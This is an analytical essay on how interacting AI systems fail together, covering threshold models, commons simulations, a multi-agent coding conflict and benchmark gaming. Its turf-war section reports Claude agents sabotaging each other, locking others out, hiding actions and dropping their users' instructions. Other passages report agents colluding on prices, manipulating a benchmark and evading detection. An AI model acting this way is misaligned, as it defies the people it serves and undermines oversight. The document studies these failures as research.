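# Remedies for failures among interacting AI systems: shared measurement, disclosure and coordination

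## How AI systems that work separately fail together

A multiparty failure is a bad outcome that results from interaction among several AI systems, or among the organisations developing them, and that none of them would have produced alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe an early, harmless case in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In 2011, two simple programs were pricing the same biology textbook on Amazon. Each adjusted its price in response to the other's, as it was written to do, and together they raised the book's price to about 24 million dollars.

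Organisations now deploy far more capable systems, and these interact more often. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may run all of them, several organisations may share a platform under agreed rules, or the agents may interact on the open internet, where no central authority exists. In each successive case, more of the possible failures are ones that a single organisation cannot prevent.

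Experts surveyed about the danger take it seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, including multi-agent risks. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 5% or more for every kind, even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could be, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss above 100 billion dollars. The survey did not cover which precautions work, and its estimates are personal judgements from people who may worry more than colleagues who did not volunteer.

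### Metric, goal and Goodhart's law

Much of the trouble comes from a problem that also affects single systems. A developer sets a system to raise a metric, which only approximates the goal, meaning what the system's owner wants. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the goal was to finish the race and the metric was a score for reaching checkpoints. An AI agent learned to loop endlessly through the checkpoints and never finished. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats this as the standard illustration of the problem. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

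*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in distinguishing four ways a metric can diverge from its goal. Noise in the metric makes the highest scores partly a matter of luck. A relation between metric and goal that holds over the ordinary range can break down at extreme values. The metric may accompany the goal without causing it, so raising the metric does not advance the goal. Another party can also exploit the gap between metric and goal on purpose. Across this literature, the gap widens as optimization gets stronger, whatever the optimizer intends, because the flaw is in the metric.

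Collective overoptimization occurs when several AI systems together push a metric, or a system they share, into a range where improving the metric further no longer serves the goal. This can happen even if no single system pushes very hard. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) describes agents that coordinate by lowering penalty scores that a designer has defined. If one of the scores penalises complex code, an agent can lower it by splitting functions into ever smaller pieces, which makes the program harder to read as the score improves.

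### Manheim's five modes

Manheim's later paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), addresses such failures most directly. It defines a multi-agent optimization failure as a case where an agent that can do well in some circumstances behaves in ways that damage its own outcome because of what other agents do. Either the agent's objective no longer tracks its goal, or the relation it had learned between actions, metric and goal has changed. The definition does not require malice or the collapse of the wider system.

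This definition covers only the failing agent's own outcome. If a group of sellers use pricing programs that settle on high prices, every seller earns more, so nothing has failed in Manheim's sense, even though buyers pay more. The wider term "multiparty failure" includes the harm to buyers.

Manheim distinguished five modes:

1. In accidental steering, several agents alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and so bring on one of the familiar single-agent failures.
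2. In coordination failure, agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible.
3. In adversarial optimization, an opponent exploits a victim's incomplete model of how others can influence the system.
4. In input spoofing and filtering, an opponent manufactures false evidence for the victim to learn from, or hides true evidence.
5. In goal co-option, an opponent controls the system on which the victim runs or relies, and uses that control to change the victim's reward, data or output.

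Adversarial optimization, spoofing and co-option all require an attacker, and the defences against them come largely from computer security. Accidental steering and coordination failure can happen even when all the parties mean well.

Manheim argued that even a competent agent can anticipate other agents only up to a point, and he used Texas Hold'em poker to show why. By his count, a version of the game without betting has about 2.8 × 10¹² possible situations with two players and 3.3 × 10¹⁵ with three, more than a thousand times as many. Betting adds a harder problem, because each player has to work out what the others' bets reveal and which are bluffs. Any agent therefore works with a simplified model of the others, and many agents treat the others as noise. Manheim concluded that failures of this kind are in some sense unavoidable wherever complex agents interact without coordinating.

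Imperfect models guarantee imperfect control, but the errors may be small. Manheim called the failures seen up to then "minimally disruptive", though he expected them to get worse as agents became more sophisticated and more numerous.

### The threshold model

Accidental steering appears in its barest form in a model that Manheim called catastrophic threshold failure. Each agent $i$ controls one variable $x_i$, and its metric $M_i$ is simply that variable. Its goal $G_i$, which is the same for every agent, depends on the sum of all the variables:

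$$M_i = x_i \qquad G_i = \begin{cases} a + \sum_j x_j & \text{if } \sum_j x_j \le T \\ a - \sum_j x_j & \text{if } \sum_j x_j > T \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is a constant and $T$ is the threshold. An increase by any agent helps all the agents up to $T$ and harms them all beyond it.

Take five agents and a threshold of 100, and let each agent observe only its own variable. With all five at 18, the total is 90 and the goal stands at $a + 90$. Now every agent pushes on to 22. The total is 110, and the goal falls to $a - 110$. Every metric has risen by 4 while the goal has dropped by 200. The result looks stranger still if the agents move one at a time:

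| Agents at 22 (the others at 18) | Total | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | $a + 90$ |
| 1 | 94 | $a + 94$ |
| 2 | 98 | $a + 98$ |
| 3 | 102 | $a - 102$ |
| 4 | 106 | $a - 106$ |
| 5 | 110 | $a - 110$ |

Two agents go from 18 to 22 and the goal improves each time. A third makes exactly the same move and costs the group 200. Only its place in the queue sets it apart, so a search for the defective agent would find nothing. A developer who tested one agent at 22, with the other four at 18, would record an improvement and approve it. (From that starting point a single agent would have to go above 28 to cross the threshold by itself.)

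The agents in this model are on the same side, so selfishness cannot explain the outcome. Matching each agent's goal more closely to its owner's wishes would not help either, because the goals are already right, but the agents cannot observe the total.

Manheim's examples come mostly from human groups. Fishing fleets in separate regions each see only their local fish, but once their combined catch passes a certain level, the whole population collapses and recovers slowly. Real fleets are usually selfish as well, which makes matters worse. Academics who each find a new way to loosen statistical standards can together degrade a whole field. His only automated example for this model is the Amazon textbook, where the agents were two fixed formulas that learned nothing. The model therefore establishes that such failures are possible, but not how often real markets or codebases contain a threshold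 like this. It also assumes a sudden flip, whereas a gentler decline past $T$ would give people time to notice.

They may well need that time. Manheim remarked that people often find such limits only when something breaks. *Take Goodhart Seriously* similarly argues that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimization will start to do harm.

Contention is a form of coordination failure in which agents with compatible goals waste effort, or block one another, by competing for the same resource. In Manheim's version, each agent spends part of a limited budget on bids, receives a share of the resource in proportion to its bid, and has only the remaining money to put that share to use. If all agents double their bids, their shares stay the same and they have less left for the work. This can happen even when the agents' goals are identical. Differences in ability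 add a further loss, since a less capable agent may win a large share and use it badly. In Manheim's example of research funding, every project may benefit everyone, yet applying for grants takes time away from research, sometimes to the point of a net loss. A warning about a threshold would do little here, and the agents instead need to agree on who gets what.

### What Manheim said about cures

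Manheim surveyed the available countermeasures and tested none of them. His paper consists of definitions, toy models and examples.

One approach is to limit how hard each agent optimizes. An agent can stop at a result that is good enough, or it can be a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-rated fraction of its options instead of always taking the top one. Manheim thought that such limits could help prevent accidental overoptimization, but would not defend against exploitative agents or systemic failures from interaction. In the threshold model, capping each of the five agents at 18 keeps the total to at most 90. If a sixth agent joins under the same cap, the total can reach 108, which exceeds the threshold even though every agent has kept to its limit. The safe cap depends on the number of agents, which no agent can tell from its own variable.

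*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some formal support for limiting agents' capabilities. Its "Goldilocks' law" states that if an agent's capabilities are limited enough, some metric exists that improves on present performance, however little information about the true goal a metric may carry. The result covers one agent with one metric and does not address who would set the limits for a group of agents with different owners.

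Another approach, specifying goals better or keeping a human in the loop, reduces surprises from a system's own objective. Manheim noted that human oversight was already infeasible in many systems, and he did not expect it to prevent exploitation any better than humans do now. He considered formal guarantees of safe behaviour promising where people understand the domain almost completely, as with the physics of avoiding car collisions, but doubtful elsewhere.

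The remaining option is to change the agents' surroundings. In one sentence, Manheim mentioned built-in failsafes, agents that fail gracefully when others exploit them, and redesigned structures for financial markets. He wanted this work done before deployment because he thought little short of a recall would stop the failures afterwards.

He also warned that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms. Some electricity markets set prices with an optimization procedure whose criteria everyone knows, so the owner of a power plant or transmission line can time its maintenance to move the price in its favour. Enron did this, legally by Manheim's account. Game theorists have worked out when such manipulation is possible and how to build mechanisms that resist it, but a proposal for coordination is incomplete until someone has looked for ways to exploit it.

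### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Manheim analyzed these failures in terms of overoptimization. Hammond and colleagues found this approach useful for some risks but too narrow for others, and they classified failures by the agents' incentives.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it by training one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling to the left. Either rule works well if everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

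Conflict is a failure in which agents whose objectives only partly overlap reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for one user, but if everybody has such an assistant, nobody can get a table. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all cooperated.

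Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders. For example, after German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices high.

Failures that share one of Manheim's modes can fall into different categories under this division. Five collaborating agents that cross a threshold have miscoordinated, while five selfish fishing fleets that cross the same threshold are in conflict. Other cases are hard to place in any category. Hammond and colleagues mention the Amazon textbook when discussing market collusion, but it is hard to see how either seller could profit from a price that no reader would pay, so accidental steering seems the better label.

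Each kind of failure responds to a different remedy. Communication alone is almost enough to fix miscoordination, because one agent can announce what it will do and the others can adapt. The agents share a goal, so none has a reason to lie or deviate, whereas agents in a conflict do. Hammond and colleagues add that when self-interested firms build the agents independently, a remedy that requires every agent to run the same learning algorithm, or that rewrites the agents' objectives, is unlikely to help.

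*Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. Standards and shared conventions can reduce miscoordination, where agents simply miss their objectives, but conflict and collusion persist because agents benefit from them. The paper also claims that, under certain conditions, agents will inevitably drift into harmful behaviour that serves their utility, whatever their safety training. It deduces this from the premise that agents maximize utility, and it is debatable how well that premise describes agents built on language models. The weaker claim, that a communication standard doesn't remove any agent's reason to collude, does not depend on that premise.

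Publishing plans may even make collusion easier. Delivery robots can publish their routes to avoid blocking each other, and petrol stations can use the same technique with their pricing plans to avoid competing. An outside observer who sees only smooth coordination cannot tell whether it is collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls this the boundary problem and lists it as unsolved. Progress in AI may make the problem more serious. Hammond and colleagues point out that greater general capability should reduce miscoordination but may worsen the outcomes of conflict and collusion.

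### Three families of remedy, and how to judge them

There are three kinds of proposed remedies. Shared measurement gives every system the same reading of the common outcome. Disclosure lets each party see what the others are doing or plan to do. Coordination rules and institutions determine what each party may do.

Suppose each of the five agents is at 18 and learns that the total is 90 and the limit is 100. Each sees room for 10 more and adds 4, so the total reaches 110 again, even though the shared measurement was accurate. If the agents disclose their plans beforehand, they can see that they would exceed the limit, but not which of them should add less. A coordination rule that lets each agent add 2 brings the total to exactly 100, but it works only if somebody knows the limit and can check what each agent does.

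Who can introduce such a rule depends on the setting. In Reid and colleagues' terms, one organisation that runs all five agents can impose it. Firms that share a platform have to agree on it, and on the open internet there may be no one to propose it to. Saeri and colleagues note that even the duty to act is in dispute: whether the companies that supply computing infrastructure should be responsible for multi-agent risks depends on how one assigns blame along a supply chain, which more data will not settle.

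A remedy should be compared with simpler alternatives. Showing that coordinated agents beat the same agents without coordination proves little if one agent could have done the job as well on the same budget. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that, given an equal budget for running the model, a team structure did not outperform one unmodified agent. The paper treats the metric used to shape the team as a proxy that optimization can distort, so it reports performance on tasks held back from that process and applies a significance test to the team's best average. A remedy for contention or overoptimization needs a comparison at least as strict, such as against a plain cap or against running fewer agents.

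An evaluation's result also depends on whose outcome the evaluator measures. An average of the five agents' metrics would have shown a 22% improvement just when the goal collapsed. The German pricing software was a success by the sellers' own measure. Someone has to measure the common outcome directly, as well as the outcome for any outsiders affected.

A remedy's hardest test is surviving parties who try to game it. Idowu and colleagues expect agents to learn to evade detection. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, a trading agent trained only to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about market conditions. They also cite a more encouraging experiment on spoofing, which means misleading a market with orders that the trader intends to cancel. Spoofers could adapt to evade each improvement in the detectors, but their spoofing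 became less effective as they did so.

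## Giving every system the same measure of the common outcome

The agents in the threshold model fail because none of them can see the total. The obvious fix is for whoever runs the shared system to publish the total, so that every agent reads the same figure before acting.

A shared measure can give agents different kinds of information. It may show the state of the resource, such as how many fish remain in a lake. It may show the limit, meaning how much the group can take before damage begins. Or it may be a test that agents agree to use to settle a dispute when they want incompatible things. The experiments suggest that a dashboard showing the state without the limit is often not enough.

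### Agents that can see the stock

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) tests how AI agents manage a shared resource when whatever one agent takes leaves less for the others. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of one language model share a simulated lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chose how much to catch. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons were left, the fishery collapsed permanently.

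The agents knew a great deal. Their instructions explained the doubling rule and told them to optimize their income over many months. They saw the stock before fishing and everyone's catch afterwards, and then they could talk. What they did not get was the limit itself, although they could work it out. With $h$ tons in the lake, the most that the group can take without shrinking next month's stock is

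$$f = \max\{x : 2(h - x) \ge h\} = \frac{h}{2}$$

The sustainable catch from a full lake is 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. A small error is enough to ruin the fishery. If each agent takes 12 tons a month, 40 tons of fish remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tons the agents would take in the third.

Piatti and colleagues ran this story and two others with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. GPT-4o did best, with 8 of its 15 groups (53.3%) lasting all twelve months, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most models had no groups that lasted the year, and many groups collapsed in the first month.

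These models date from 2024 and earlier, so the differences between scenarios are more informative than the absolute scores, which are out of date. GPT-4-turbo preserved the fishery in all five runs and the pasture in none, although both scenarios used the same numbers. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, whereas the pasture involves both grass and sheep. They also gave each model separate test questions about how much to harvest when acting alone. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and scores on these questions correlated closely with survival in the simulation (R² = 0.92). An accurate measure of the stock helps an agent only if it can work out from that measure how much to harvest.

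For the four models that survived most often, removing conversation raised overuse of the resource by 22%. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable level. They could see the stock with or without conversation, but talking let them use that information to set a rule that they all at least promised to follow.

A newer model did not remove the difficulty. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and allowed no messages. Agents that saw the pool and everyone's past harvests, and simply reasoned about what to do next, kept the resource alive for 26.5% of the twelve rounds on average, or about three rounds. (This figure measures how long groups lasted, so it is not comparable with the share of groups that finished.)

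### A reserve drained in plain view

In GovSim, agents may fail because they get the arithmetic wrong or because they expect the others to be greedy. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, built a setting in which it is easier to tell whether a group could have done better. Four copies of one model act as households that both produce and use electricity. They share an energy reserve with a capacity of 60 kWh, which opens half full. Each day the reserve refills by

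$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where $S$ is the energy in the reserve, $K$ its current capacity and $r$ its regeneration rate. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full and stops when it is empty. Heavy use also wears down the capacity.

Every household needs 10 kWh a night and produces a surplus of 7.25 kWh a day, leaving a shortfall of 2.75 kWh, or 11 kWh for the group. The experimenters kept this demand fixed and lowered $r$, which raised the ratio of the group's demand to the fastest possible refill from 0.8 to 1.2. When the ratio is above 1, the reserve cannot supply everyone's full demand indefinitely, but the households can still preserve it by switching off some of their flexible demand, which is 3 kWh each.

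Each round, an agent saw its own surplus, demand and battery, together with the reserve's level, condition, capacity and expected inflow. The instructions included a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower future capacity for everyone, including the agent itself. Agents could not see one another's contributions or withdrawals, could not communicate, and did not know how many rounds remained. Nobody told them the reserve level at which refilling is fastest or the ratio of demand to refill, and nobody told them to preserve the reserve. Each agent's objective was to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run.

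Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each combination of model and ratio ten times, for 24 rounds each. They scored the outcome by the reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve closed the night below the level of fastest refilling:

| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
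| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy while it could meet demand but overdrew it once it could not. At a ratio of 1.2, they nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. This hurt the agents themselves, who had to buy expensive backup electricity, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run.

The shortage was mild enough to manage. At a ratio of 1.2, the opening display showed an expected inflow of 9.17 kWh, or about 2.3 kWh for each of the four households, against a need of 2.75 kWh each. If each household had given up roughly half a kilowatt-hour of its 3 kWh of flexible demand, the reserve would have stayed near its opening level.

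The researchers used a planner benchmark to confirm that depletion was avoidable. They calculated, outside the simulation, the single policy that would serve all four households best if all of them followed it. With the same actions and physics the agents faced, this policy left no reserve gap at any of the four ratios. In a companion calculation, each household pursued only its own service. These selfish households also preserved the reserve when they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. At 90% they drained it, leaving a gap of 0.582 at the highest ratio, close to Grok's 0.576.

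Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the result. The agents behaved like households that care too little about later rounds, but the experiment cannot distinguish between possible causes such as poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate. Greater reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not improve GPT's or Grok's.

This experiment shows that an accurate, regularly updated reading of the common state can fail to protect a resource, even when the agents have a selfish reason to protect it. It tested no remedies, so it does not show whether a stated limit, a view of the others' withdrawals or a chance to talk would have saved the reserve.

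### Telling agents where the limit is

GovSim includes a test of stating the limit, although Piatti and colleagues presented it as a test of moral reasoning. In philosophy, universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. To encourage this, the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The sentence gave the amount, which in the pollution story was 10 units per factory, the sustainable total already divided by five.

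This addition lengthened survival by four months on average. The effect on the share of groups that lasted the whole year varied greatly by model, as this selection shows (five runs per cell, before and after the addition):

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% → 100% | 20% → 100% | 40% → 100% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 20% → 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% → 100% | 0% → 60% | 0% → 0% |
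| Llama-3-70B | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The sentence supplies the limit, suggests an equal share for each agent and draws attention to what happens if all of them exceed it. No group received the moral question without the number, so the improvement may have little to do with morality. This is encouraging for shared measurement, because a model that cannot work out the limit can often stay within one that someone else has calculated.

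A partial replication gave similar results. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) ran the fishery three times per setup. Large models sustained it with or without the extra sentence, while smaller models failed without the sentence. Stating the limit seems to help most when agents would otherwise miscalculate it, and to help little when they can calculate it themselves, at least in the easiest of the three stories.

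Real limits are seldom as exact as GovSim's. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty about a limit affects cooperation among people. Players could spend money to keep their group from crossing a threshold beyond which everyone suffered a large loss. Groups usually avoided the threshold when they knew where it lay, but cooperation broke down and they crossed it when they knew only a wide range. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same researchers varied the width of the range and found that narrowing it changed behaviour only once the uncertainty fell below a certain level.

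A simple calculation shows why such a line should exist. Suppose that five agents each gain 1 for every unit they take, and that each loses 30 if the group crosses a limit. If the limit is exactly 100 and the total is already 100, an agent that takes one more unit gains 1 and loses 30, so every agent stops. Now suppose the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 80 and 120. Starting from 80, each additional unit raises the chance of crossing by one in forty, so the agent that takes it gains 1 and has an expected loss of only 30/40, or 0.75. Every agent therefore keeps taking units until the total reaches 120 and a crossing is certain, by which point each has gained 8 and lost 30.

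For a range of width $w$, an agent's expected loss per unit is $30/w$, so an individual agent benefits from restraint only when $w$ is below 30. The group's expected loss is five times as large, $150/w$, so the group benefits from restraint up to a width of 150. Between 30 and 150, the agents face a social dilemma that they would not face if the limit were known. Reducing the range from 120 to 60 would halve the uncertainty but leave them in that dilemma.

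Publishing a cautious limit does not solve this problem. If an authority announces an official limit of 80 but everybody knows the real limit could be as high as 120, the expected loss from taking the eighty-first unit is still 0.75. The announced limit also needs a penalty for overuse. Agents that fully share a goal do better, because each counts the whole group's loss as its own and will accept a margin of safety.

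Barrett and Dannenberg studied people, and GovSim's agents never faced an uncertain limit, so it is still unknown how language models respond to one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite other laboratory studies of people in which uncertainty about the size of a resource also increased overuse. Their own energy reserve had no such uncertainty, but the agents still drained it.

### A yardstick for settling disputes

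The agents in these experiments seek a share of the same thing. A measure serves a different purpose when agents' goals are incompatible. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a "turf war" of this kind. The AI developer asked three copies of one of its Claude models to translate the same piece of Python server software, each into a different programming language. At first, none had any information that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

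Every model tested soon interpreted the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction. The agents undid one another's changes, locked one another out and hid what they were doing. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached a settlement within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5's episodes ended in a truce. Some agents apologised, removed their own sabotage and asked a human to decide.

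In some episodes that ended in a truce, a Mythos agent first won by shutting the others out, and only then reversed its actions and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that being better at carrying out tasks does not by itself make a model better at coordinating, and may let it use force sooner.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the software performed in each language and to let the winner keep the codebase. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had proposed an objective, verifiable test, noting in its reasoning that Rust would probably win. It looked for criteria that the others would see as neutral, and in one passage it reminded itself to avoid being seen as "metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded.

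The contest ended the fight. All three parties could check the result, and the losers accepted it. But the measure was common only in that everyone used it. Judging by performance largely determined the winner, and the party that stood to gain had proposed it. A test of how easily the owner's staff could maintain the code might have produced a different winner.

The contest also measured speed, which no user had asked for; each had only told their agent which language to use. Two of the three agents abandoned those instructions because of a bargain their users had never seen. An agent can avoid this problem by stopping to ask a human, though this resolves the conflict more slowly. If a contest is used to decide, the people affected should choose the criterion, preferably before anyone knows which side it favours.

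The evidence is thin. Anthropic tested its own models, reports the contests as a handful of observations, and did not compare agents that had a ready-made measure of the common outcome with agents that had none. It also counted any settlement that all three agents accepted as a truce, so the 98% figure does not show how many settlements served the users.

### From a common number to separate shares

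An accurate measure helps most when agents share a goal and can tell from the measure what they need to do. Even then, they need a way to divide what the measure shows is available, and identical agents are surprisingly bad at this.

Yuan and colleagues prove why. Suppose that two copies of a model must complete eight tasks without communicating, each choosing one task at a time, and that a step is wasted if both pick the same one. If they have the same information and respond to it in the same way, each picks task $k$ with the same probability $p_k$. The probability of a clash is then the sum of the squares $p_k^2$, which can never be less than 1/8. Finishing in the minimum of four steps requires four choices in a row without a clash, and the chance of that is at most

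$$\frac{7}{8} \times \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.27$$

No prompt or degree of randomness can raise this bound as long as the copies choose in the same way. A better shared measure cannot raise it either, because it gives every copy the same information. The copies need something that tells them apart, such as a number or a role, and a common rule for turning it into separate shares.

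Their method provides this through instructions alone. Each agent works out whether the group must divide the resource, derives a division for everyone and takes the share assigned to its own label. In GovSim, this raised the average time a resource lasted from 26.5% of the twelve rounds to 85.2%, and the total harvest from 155 to 400 units. Hiding the other agents' past harvests made no significant difference. Asking agents to predict one another's behaviour was much less effective, at 32.2% of the rounds, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest before they do.

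Agents that divide a shared pool still need the right limit on how much to take. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step that identifies the pool as contested, survival fell to 58.1%, because the agents divided up the whole pool instead of only the part that would grow back. The method also relies on every agent following the same instructions. All the agents in these runs used the same model and prompt, which is plausible within one organisation but much less so among competing firms.

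A division has little effect on an agent that rejects the common goal. In a further GovSim experiment, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth instructed to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The newcomer could see the same stock as the others. The share of groups that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and average earnings nearly halved. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they could not force it to.

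In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a simulated fishery and can write and vote on rules that the simulation enforces, including penalties for excessive catches, transfers between agents and expulsion. When fish were abundant, the ability to make rules raised the rate at which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared under the most severe scarcity, when the harvest could not feed all five and a rule would have had to determine who went without. The agents drafted rules that would have saved the group, some by removing members, but voted them down.

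## Shared benchmarks, and what happens when many developers optimize for them

The Rust agent in Anthropic's experiment settled a dispute by proposing a test that it expected to win. AI developers can do something similar when they release a model, by reporting only the tests on which it does well. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. If all developers report results on the same benchmark, they can't choose a test that favors their own model, and anyone can compare their claims. A leaderboard is a public ranking of those results.

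When many developers are judged by the same benchmark, they all have a reason to optimize for it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that AI companies promote new models with coding scores and that other companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. Goodhart's law then applies to all the developers at once, which can lead to collective overoptimization, where scores keep rising but buyers can learn less and less from them about how well the models work.

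Benchmark scores can rise without real improvement in four ways. A developer can make many attempts and publish the luckiest (selection), or use earlier scores to work out what the test rewards (adaptation). The model may have trained on the test questions or their answers (contamination). The test may also contain questions marked by a rule that gives points for something other than a correct answer (faulty items). A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent the others.

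### Publishing the best of many tries

The effect of selection is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer tests $N$ variants of a model, all equally good. Each measured score is the true score $\beta$ plus a random error, because any test has a limited number of questions or votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ (the standard error), the expected best score is

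$$E[\text{best}] = \beta + \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, N\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For 27 variants the integral comes to about 2.0. A developer that publishes the best of 27 therefore gains about two standard errors, although no variant is better than any other.

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and sets its chance of beating model $j$ at $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. Some developers could test unreleased variants there and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues counted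 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google between January and March, and none from any academic laboratory.

They also ran an experiment of their own. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site's operators that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, which gives these expected gains:

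| Equally good variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The site's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objects that a simulation by Singh and colleagues, which produced much larger gains, assumed an arbitrary spread among the variants. That objection is fair, because the simulated gain depends on the spread. Singh and colleagues themselves report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The operators' figure of 11 points matches the calculation above for 50 variants and a standard error of about 5 points, which a model reaches once it has collected more votes.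 So the two sides agree that the bias exists, and differ mostly over how many votes a score is based on when people read it.

LMArena adds that the bias shrinks to zero as new votes arrive after release. If a score weights all votes equally, with $n$ cast before the selection and $m$ after it, a fraction $n/(n+m)$ of the bias remains. If more than 10 variants had been in testing at once, the operators planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. For a model that entered with 2,000 votes, half the bias would remain when the label was removed. Scoring the selected model only on votes cast after the selection would remove all of the bias.

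The operators also argue that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is what a benchmark is for. This argument is reasonable when the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two different candidates for a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. But part of that gap is noise as well, and the rest reflects what Arena voters like, which may not be what a developer's customers need.

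Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they established that Meta could have gained from selecting among them, but not how much it did. LMArena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows.

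Opening private testing to everyone would be fairer, but would not make the scores more accurate. If every developer tests 27 variants, each developer's score rises by the same two standard errors and none gains an advantage, while volunteers vote on models that no one will release. This is an example of contention, as in Manheim's bidding model.

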